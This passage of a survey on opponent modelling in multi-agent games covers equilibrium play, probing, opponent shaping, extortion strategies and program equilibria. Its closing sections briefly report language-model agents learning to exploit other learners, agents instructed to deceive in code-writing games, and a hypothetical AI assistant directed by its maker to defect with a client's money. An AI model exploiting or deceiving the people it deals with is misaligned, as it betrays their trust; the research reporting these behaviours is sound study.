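Poker programs can beat the best human players without modelling them. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes Libratus as the first AI to defeat top humans at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus was designed to play as close to equilibrium as possible. Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games because any loss the other agent takes by departing from its equilibrium policy is a gain for the agent. Every equilibrium also gives an agent the same payoff, and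 neither agent loses if they follow different ones, so they don't have to coordinate on one.

This fails with three players, even if their payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three agents each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. It is an equilibrium for all three agents to show heads, to show tails, or to toss a coin, and each agent's expected payoff is 0 in each equilibrium. But an agent that plays the heads equilibrium while the others play the tails equilibrium loses 2 every round. If it tosses a coin while the other two always show the same side, it differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. An agent that notices which side they show can match them and lose nothing.

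In mixed-motive settings, an agent can still guarantee itself a payoff, but often only a low one. A stag hunter can secure 3 by always taking the hare, and an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can secure 1 per round by always defecting. Both policies guard against another agent that wants to do harm. With a willing partner, the hunter could get 4, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma could get 3 per round. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that restricted Nash responses and similar methods are specific to two-player zero-sum games. For games with more players, Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst case of the agent's starting policy as the guarantee, but which policy counts as optimal in those games is an open question.

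Even in two-player zero-sum games, an agent without a model wins much less than it could against weak opponents. The near-equilibrium program in Johanson and colleagues' tests won 93 from A60, about 4 percent of what the best response won. If the game has several equilibrium policies, an agent can recover part of this loss at no risk by using its model to choose among them. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) confirms in Kuhn poker that these policies all do equally well against a perfect opponent but differ against one that folds too often.

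A policy's worst-case performance can also be a misleading measure of how well it will do. Davis (2015) points to extensive evidence that exploitability correlates poorly with results against actual opponents, since it doesn't reflect how likely the worst case is. An agent that minimises exploitability may give up winnings to protect itself against an opponent it will never meet.

### What a probe costs

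An agent can also improve a model it doubts by choosing actions that test it. As in type-based reasoning, a planner that accounts for how its beliefs will change can weigh what it would learn from a test against what it might lose, which depends on how the other agent reacts.

Suppose that two agents have cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first wonders whether the second cooperates unconditionally and could be exploited. It can test this by defecting once and then cooperating for a round while it sees how the other reacts. If ten rounds follow the defection, the probe has the following effects compared with cooperating throughout:

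| The other agent's policy | Round of the probe | Next round | Last nine rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | +2 | 0 | +18 | +20 |
| Tit-for-tat | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Trigger | +2 | −3 | −18 | −19 |

If the other agent is either an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player, the probe is worthwhile when the chance of unconditional cooperation is above about 5 percent. If the alternative is the trigger policy instead, that chance has to be above 49 percent. An agent that probes a trigger player learns which policy it is facing only after it has lost the other's cooperation for good.

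In poker, a player who folds does not show its cards, so passive observation is misleading. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the example of an opponent that is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand and either calls or folds when the agent bets. The agent sees the opponent's cards only after a call. If it uses only the hands it has seen to estimate how often the opponent folds strong hands, the estimate will always be zero, however long they play.

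The agent can correct this by playing so that the opponent's cards are shown whenever it doesn't fold. The agent can then infer the folded hands by subtraction. If the opponent should hold a strong hand 50 percent of the time but calls and shows one only 30 percent of the time, it must be folding one the remaining 20 percent of the time.

Guo calculates how often an agent can reach the situation it wants to observe without its worst-case loss exceeding a set limit. The agent can reach some situations only by accepting a possible loss. At first, doubling the accepted loss per hand doubles how often the agent gets there and halves the number of hands it needs, so the total amount at risk stays about the same. In a test over a million hands against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, safe probes raised the gain the program could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692. The calculation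 assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed, even when probed.

Probes can also be wasted. Li and Huang compared their program with one that switches to exploitation only after a probe proves profitable. Against 12 opponents that each deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations, the second program never found enough evidence to switch, so it kept probing at a loss. Some probes, however, don't lower the expected payoff. Guo cites work by Hoehn and colleagues, who chose among poker strategies of equal value to learn about the opponent faster.

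### How planners cope with a wrong model

The harm a wrong model does also depends on the planner that uses it. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) compared two planners in Ground War, a simple real-time strategy game in which two sides move forces around a map. One was a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm (RHEA), which starts with a plan of up to four actions, makes random changes and keeps those that improve the predicted result. The other was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible continuations and runs more simulations of the moves that look best. Each planner could run only 50 simulations per decision.

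Goodman and Lucas gave the planners opponent models based on simple scripted players. One script, H3, attacks only when it outnumbers the defenders ten to one. The table gives win rates against H3 and average win rates in a tournament against many kinds of player. Each planner had its own tournament, so the averages can be compared only for the same planner.

| Planner | Model of the opponent | Wins against H3 | Tournament average |
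|---|---|---|---|
| RHEA | None | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| RHEA | H3 | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| MCTS | None | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| MCTS | H3 | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| MCTS | Plans the same way | 49.0% | 54.5% |

With a correct model of H3, both planners beat H3 more often than with no model (assuming that the opponent would give no new orders), but they did worse over the whole tournament. RHEA lost the benefit after only small changes to how cautiously the modelled opponent attacked. It did better against H3 than without a model only when the modelled opponent required odds of at least nine to one to attack. MCTS did better against H3 with every version tested, including very inaccurate ones. Over the tournament, it did best when it assumed that its opponent planned the same way it did.

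Goodman and Lucas suspected that an inaccurate model harms RHEA more than MCTS because RHEA's plans depend on predictions several moves ahead, whereas MCTS spends most of its effort on the next move. When they shortened RHEA's plans to a single action, moderately wrong models no longer did significant harm, but performance still fell steeply as the model became less accurate. Plan length therefore explains only part of the difference.

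## Influencing other agents that learn

An agent that plans against a fixed policy can only respond to it. If the other agent learns, its later policy depends partly on what it experiences now, so the first agent's actions also affect the policy it will face later. In a mixed-motive setting, an agent that only predicts and responds is then at a disadvantage, because another agent can plan for its responses and steer its behavior.

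*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) describes two strategies for leading a "follower", an agent that learns a best response. Its clearest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If neither swerves, each gets 1.

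The first strategy, Bully, always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff once the follower has adapted to that action. Here, Bully always goes straight. The follower learns to swerve, since 1.5 is more than 1, and Bully gets 3.5. If Bully always swerved, the follower would learn to go straight, since 3.5 is more than 3, and Bully would get only 1.5.

Godfather combines an offer with a threat. It looks for a pair of actions that gives each agent a higher payoff than it could guarantee itself. In Chicken, both agents swerve. Godfather plays its half of the pair if the other agent played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise it plays the action that limits the other agent to the payoff that agent could have guaranteed itself, which is 1.5 in Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat.

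Littman and Stone tested both strategies against Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The learners chose at random 10 percent of the time. One kind had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last action. The table shows the leader's average payoff at the end of 30,000 rounds, and the payoff a learner got when paired with another of its kind.

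| Game | Learner's memory | Bully | Godfather | Two learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | None | 3.38 | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| Chicken | Own last action | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Own last action | 1.20 | 2.95 | 1.20 |

Bully earns the most in Chicken, where the follower earns about 1.5. It achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a follower defects whatever Bully does. Godfather gets almost full cooperation in that game, but only from a learner with a memory. Its punishment comes one round after the defection, so a learner without a memory cannot connect the two.

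Leading can also help both sides. In a version of the stag hunt, two memoryless learners averaged 1.43 out of a possible 3 because they often settled on the worse equilibrium. Bully kept choosing the cooperative action until the learner chose it too, and averaged 2.85.

Both strategies assume that the other agent will adapt. Two Bullies in Chicken crash every round and get 1 each. Carrying out a threat can also reduce the payoff of the agent that made it, so Cooper, Lee and colleagues compute punishments that deter the other agent while reducing the punisher's payoff as little as possible. Human bidders use threats of this kind in US auctions of radio spectrum, where the law forbids them to negotiate. If one bidder competes for a licence that another wants, the other can retaliate by bidding up the price of the first bidder's licences.

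### Extortion

Godfather offers equal terms in the prisoner's dilemma, but Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that an agent can enforce unequal ones. Each of their strategies depends only on the previous round, so it can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In the example below, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extortioner's move comes first in each pair.

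| Previous round | Probability of cooperating | Change in cooperation | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating minus its move in the previous round, where cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. The extortioner's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times the other agent's, whatever the other agent does.

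Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the cooperator averages 1.91. Against an agent that always defects, both average 1. Tit-for-tat does no better, because it gives both agents the same average, and 1 is the only equal score that fits the three-to-one rule. A longer memory doesn't help the extortioner's opponent either.

A learner that maximizes only its own payoff therefore yields to extortion. Press and Dyson simulated learners that changed their strategies in small steps to increase their own payoff against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully, receiving a payoff of 1.59 while the extortioner received 3.94.

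Extortion fails against another extortioner. In a comment on the website Edge about Press and Dyson (2012), the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that if each agent insists on a larger share than the other, neither gains anything. If both use an extortion factor of 3, both score 1.

The same mathematics allows a fairer arrangement. An agent that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2 after the four outcomes gives the other agent an average of exactly 3, even if the other always defects. Press suggested that two agents who know this could make an enforceable treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it for a while if its own score drops. Neither can gain by cheating, since neither controls its own score. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) extends this kind of control to discounted games and to nonlinear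 payoff relationships.

### Predicting the next learning step

The extortioner uses probabilities calculated in advance, whereas the agent in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) works out during training how to influence another learner. Such methods are known as opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest, which is the gradient ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent computes its update in three steps:

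1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step, assuming that the other is a naive learner: Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the other's assumed learning rate.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step: V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
3. It differentiates this estimate with respect to θ₁, taking into account that θ₁ affects the predicted step.

The resulting direction for θ₁ is

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term multiplies agent 1's gain from a change in agent 2's policy by agent 1's influence on that change. The model here predicts how agent 2 will learn, whereas explicit models normally predict what the other agent will do.

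For example, suppose that agent 2 does agent 1 a favour with probability y, and agent 1 returns each favour with probability x. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so V₁ = y(3 − x) and V₂ = y(3x − 1). If agent 1 is naive, its gradient is −y, so it learns to return fewer favours. Once x is below a third, agent 2 learns to stop doing favours. LOLA adds η × (3 − x) × 3 to this gradient. With η = 0.1, x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, the total is −0.2 + 0.81 = 0.61, so agent 1 learns to return more favours, which leads agent 2 to do more.

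If agent 2 is naive and both keep learning in small steps, x settles at 1/3 and y at 0.8. Agent 1 then gains 2.13 per round and agent 2 gains nothing. The term that starts the cooperation also causes this unequal split.

Foerster and colleagues found a milder version of this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent named on the left.

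| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners almost always end up defecting against each other, while two LOLA agents mostly learn to cooperate. The LOLA agents' policies were consistent with tit-for-tat in 81 percent of 50 runs, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. An agent does better by using LOLA whether its partner is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. A naive learner also gains from being paired with a LOLA agent, though less than the LOLA agent does.

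These agents could see each other's parameters. LOLA worked less well when agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took both colours equally often. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate them.

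### When both agents try to shape each other

LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. This can hurt both agents, as in the Tandem game, where they choose how hard to push, x and y, and receive 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)². Naive learners stop when x + y = 1, which gives each of them 0 if they push equally. A LOLA agent pushes harder because it predicts that the other will back off in response. With η = 0.1, two LOLA agents stop at x + y = 1.25, where each gets −0.31 if they push equally. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to both agents "accelerating forwards" because each expects the other to comply.

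That paper's remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with LookAhead, as *LOQA* (2024) explains. LookAhead predicts the other agent's next step without trying to influence it. The blend has strong convergence guarantees, but each agent still wrongly assumes the other is naive.

A designer could instead have each agent assume that the other uses LOLA, or that the other assumes this too, and so on. Foerster and colleagues found that one extra level gave no advantage against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed in *COLA* that adding levels may not lead to a stable answer. For example, in the Tandem game with η = 1, each extra level roughly doubles the size of the step.

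COLA avoids the levels by looking directly for a pair of consistent learning rules, meaning that each is the right way to shape an agent that uses the other. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks to output the agents' updates and penalise any inconsistency between them. In their tests in Chicken, two agents using the standard approximate form of LOLA crash, as do two using Stable Opponent Shaping, but COLA agents swerve if they assume a high enough learning rate.

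Many researchers had blamed LOLA's pushiness on its false assumption about the other agent. Willi and colleagues proved that this cannot be the whole explanation, because consistent agents can still be too pushy in the Tandem game. COLA also requires access to the other agent's payoffs and parameters, and at low assumed learning rates it defects in the prisoner's dilemma, as the other methods do.

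*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a later method, Advantage Alignment, that is easier to scale. It adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning so that an agent learns to favour actions that help the others if its recent results were better than it expected, and actions that hurt them if its results were worse. This resembles tit-for-tat, but it works with continuous actions and more than two agents.

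### Shaping without a model of learning

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) influences how another agent learns without predicting its learning step. It sets up a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the original game. After each episode, the other agent learns from it, and M-FOS then chooses its next policy. M-FOS aims to maximise its total payoff over many episodes, so it can accept a poor result now to teach the other agent behaviour that benefits M-FOS later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this larger game by trial and error, without knowledge of how the other agent learns. M-FOS receives the other agent's current policy when the original game is small, but relies on past play alone when the original game is larger.

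M-FOS discovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategy on its own when playing against naive learners. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it starts with something like tit-for-tat, which teaches the learner to cooperate, and then alternates between extortion and outright defection. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

Two M-FOS agents trained together learned to cooperate and did better than two LOLA agents. This depended on a training schedule in which each agent first faced only naive learners, then met the other M-FOS agent more and more often. Without such a schedule, the outcome of training two learners together depends heavily on where they start.

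*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied a similar method to agents built on language models. These agents learned to exploit other learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and to guide them to the better equilibrium in a stag hunt.

### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

M-FOS still treats the shaping agent, which learns slowly, and the naive learner, which learns fast, as different kinds of agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combines both roles in one agent. Its agents are small sequence models, which are neural networks that read the whole history of an episode before each move. Training changes an agent's weights slowly, over many episodes. The weights stay fixed within an episode, but the agent can still adapt to its partner because its input includes the history.

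The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent trained against another learning agent in half of its episodes, and against fixed strategies in the other half. These strategies had random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. In ten runs with different random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, although each tried to maximise only its own payoff.

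Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. It also collapsed when they told the agents at the start of each episode who their partner was, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. More accurate information about the other agent made both agents worse off.

Weis and colleagues explain this by training the agents in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify which one it was facing and switch to a best response within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, rewarding it for cooperating while taking a larger share for itself. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up cooperating.

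Unlike Sigmund and Nowak's pair of extortioners, who get nothing because their strategies are fixed, Weis and colleagues' extortioners adapt within and between episodes, so each can teach the other. An agent that already knows who its partner is doesn't need to learn from the partner's moves, so the partner has less influence over it.

The researchers used two training methods. The first produces an explicit model, a network that predicts upcoming moves and rewards, and the agent uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before acting. The researchers' analysis relates the result to the embedded equilibria of Meulemans and colleagues. The second method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, trains a policy without such predictions. Both led to cooperation in the full experiment, so the explicit model was not essential. In the staged version, however, pairs without one sometimes fell back into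 mutual defection. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, and every fixed strategy they used based its moves on only the previous round.

### Cooperating with agents of the same kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, took a more explicit approach. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

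Here Rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another agent j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability that i assigns to j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Agent i therefore values j's payoff in proportion to how likely it thinks j is to value i's payoff in the same way.

Suppose the agent can pay 1 to give another agent 3. Doing so adds 3B − 1 to its utility, so it gives if B is above a third. B starts at 0.5, so it gives at first. Suppose also that the remaining probability is divided equally between selfish agents and altruists, who value everyone's payoff as much as their own, and that agents take the wrong action 2.5 percent of the time. If the other agent then keeps its money for no apparent reason, B falls to about 0.05 and the first agent stops giving.

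If the other agent had a good reason to keep its money, B should fall much less. A reciprocator also refuses to help an agent it thinks is selfish, so the Bayesian Reciprocator has to estimate what the other agent believes about it. In an I-POMDP this would require nested models. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid them by assuming that agents who saw the same events draw the same conclusions. The agent then needs only one set of beliefs for each group that shares observations.

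The Bayesian Reciprocator competed with selfish and altruistic agents in simulated evolution, where types that earned more became more common. Across a varied set of games, it was the most common type whenever pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, it beat selfish agents at error rates of up to almost 30 percent. When agents met only once but could watch each other's interactions, it still did well unless they misperceived at least 7.5 percent of what they saw.

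In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with tit-for-tat, constant defection, an extortionate strategy with a factor of 2 and several others. It was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The simple cooperative strategies broke down when the error rate exceeded 10 percent, but the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated rates two to three times as high. It becomes more forgiving as it grows more confident in a partner, whereas the simple strategies forgive by a fixed rule.

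The simulation behind these results favoured the explicit model in two ways. The model's prior covered every type of agent in the simulation, and none of its competitors was a learner that tried to shape it, as M-FOS would. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but a shaping agent could adopt it for a while and defect near the end.

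### Whether better models help cooperation

M-FOS exploits naive learners and cooperates with its equals, and LOLA shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In these experiments, modelling led to exploitation mainly when one agent was much better at it than the other. But improving every agent's models may not produce cooperation, since the agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment defected when they had the most information, and two LOLA agents can crash in Chicken.

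Being easy to influence can also be a disadvantage. A threat is worth making only if the target is likely to give in, so an agent known to respond to threats will attract more of them. Littman and Stone note that an agent may gain by convincing a leader that it cannot recognise the effects of its own actions. In Chicken, if an agent goes straight more than half the time whatever the leader does, the leader does better by swerving.

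But an agent that ignores all threats also loses the benefits of Godfather's offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather and a learner with a memory both scored close to 3, while the learner that could not understand the threat usually kept defecting. An agent therefore does better if its response depends on the terms. In Willi and colleagues' version of the ultimatum game, for example, one agent proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. If the other accepts the unfair split only 60 percent of the time, proposing it brings an average of $4.80, so the proposer does better with the fair split.

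Refusing offers works only if the proposer predicts the refusals or learns from them. Press and Dyson make the same point about extortion. An agent with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both sides worse off, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demands. Refusing is useless if the extortioner has set its strategy and no longer adjusts it.

Suppose the agent has 100 rounds left against the extortioner with a factor of 3. If it refuses to cooperate for ten rounds, it loses about 9 points, because it gets about 1 per round instead of 1.91. If the extortioner then switches to fair cooperation, the agent gains about 98 points over the other 90 rounds. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above about 9 percent. To estimate that chance, the agent needs a model of whether and how the extortioner learns. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that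 "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation.

People seem to give in to extortion when they know resistance is useless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against either extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

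## Agents that can read or simulate each other's programs

An agent that models another from its past behaviour can be wrong, because the other may act differently in a new situation. If the other agent is a program whose code is available, the first can in principle work out exactly what it will do. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

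Cooperation can be stable even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if the players' programs can read each other's code. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The usual argument for defecting doesn't apply because it holds the other player's action fixed, and here switching programs changes that action.

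Tennenholtz proved a more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls a folk theorem. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1. One program could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time, each only if the other's code is what it expects. The players would get 1.8 and 3.8, and neither could gain by switching programs. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

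The identity test is also brittle. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that an extra space is enough to break it. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. The test compares text and never predicts what the other program will do, so it treats a harmless difference like a hostile one. (*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies programs that respond to degrees of similarity instead.)

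### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms never prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

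Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then the system can prove S.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves. If L were provable, the system could also prove that L is provable, and could combine the two to prove S. By assumption, S is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L means. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove L, and therefore S.

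Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make S true. This implication is provable in the system from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem S is also provable, and both searches succeed.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but none to defect, even though mutual defection might seem equally consistent. FairBot's mirror image is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, and two of these defect against each other by the same argument. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns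 each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since FairBot cannot be exploited, it defects and the other program cooperates.

A real program can check proofs only up to some maximum length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs and used it to show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of this result.

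FairBot responds to what the other program does, so it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, getting 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots.

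### Cooperation by simulation

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is a large neural network, but an agent can still run it to see what it does. However, two programs that simply simulate each other never finish, which is the regress that reflective oracles avoid in theory. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that can stop because it cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

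When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. The average number of programs in the chain, including the original, is therefore 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and fewer than 1 percent of chains contain more than 100 programs. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each.

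An unconditional defector gains little against this program. With ε = 0.05, the program cooperates 5 percent of the time and otherwise predicts the defection and defects too. The defector's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. Defecting only some of the time also yields less than 3. With ε = 0.01, the defector would average 1.04, but the average chain would contain 100 programs. If ε is above a third, though, a player can gain by defecting occasionally, because the program too often cooperates regardless of what the player does.

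Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to simulations of the other player instead of earlier rounds. A player that defects therefore loses the other's cooperation in the only round they play. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program also cooperates with FairBot, so the two players don't need to agree on a design.

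With three players, this method may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so it runs fewer levels than the program that called it. This shared randomness lets simulation support nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, including some that it can't support otherwise.

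### When simulation has a price

So far, we have assumed that reading and simulating don't reduce an agent's payoff. If they reduce it even a little, the best reply to a FairBot is to cooperate unconditionally and avoid that loss. But then the FairBot's player has no reason to check either, and could do better by defecting.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the case in which only one player can simulate the other, at a price. In its main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice leaves her money in the bank.

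Now suppose Bobble shares the code and Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. In a new equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble, while Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, because a defection succeeds one time in six. Alice expects $16,250 whether she simulates or not. Both do better than they would with no deal.

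Alice would not pay for a simulation if Bobble never defected. If the price fell to $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 percent of the time, but Alice would simulate as often as before, because she has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The bad equilibrium also remains, because if Alice is confident enough that Bobble will defect, she walks away without paying to check.

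Kovařík and colleagues prove that this improvement occurs generally when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. More precisely, suppose both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could openly commit to an action first. Then, apart from some cases involving ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that using it subtracts little enough from the simulating player's payoff.

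In other games, simulation can benefit one player at the other's expense. In zero-sum games, it never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player. In Chicken, it can hurt the simulator and help the simulated player. A driver who always simulates the other will swerve if the other is going to go straight, so the other can safely go straight, as Bully did against a learner. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who knows that its partner will simulate it can safely go for the stag, which eliminates the worse equilibrium.

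Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100, and the first would protect their share with a four-letter password. The second could steal that share by guessing the password, but a wrong guess leads to jail, so without simulation the second doesn't try. If the second can easily simulate the first choosing a password, the theft will succeed. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

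### Language models that read and write programs

Neural networks cannot easily read each other's weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that a network can have billions of weights, too many for another network to take easily as input. Networks that behave the same way can also have very different weights. The researchers therefore write each policy as source code and use a language model to interpret it.

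In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Because the partner never defected, the test did not measure how well the models predict retaliation.

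Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs for the same game and for the Coin Game. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where this helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much higher than them.

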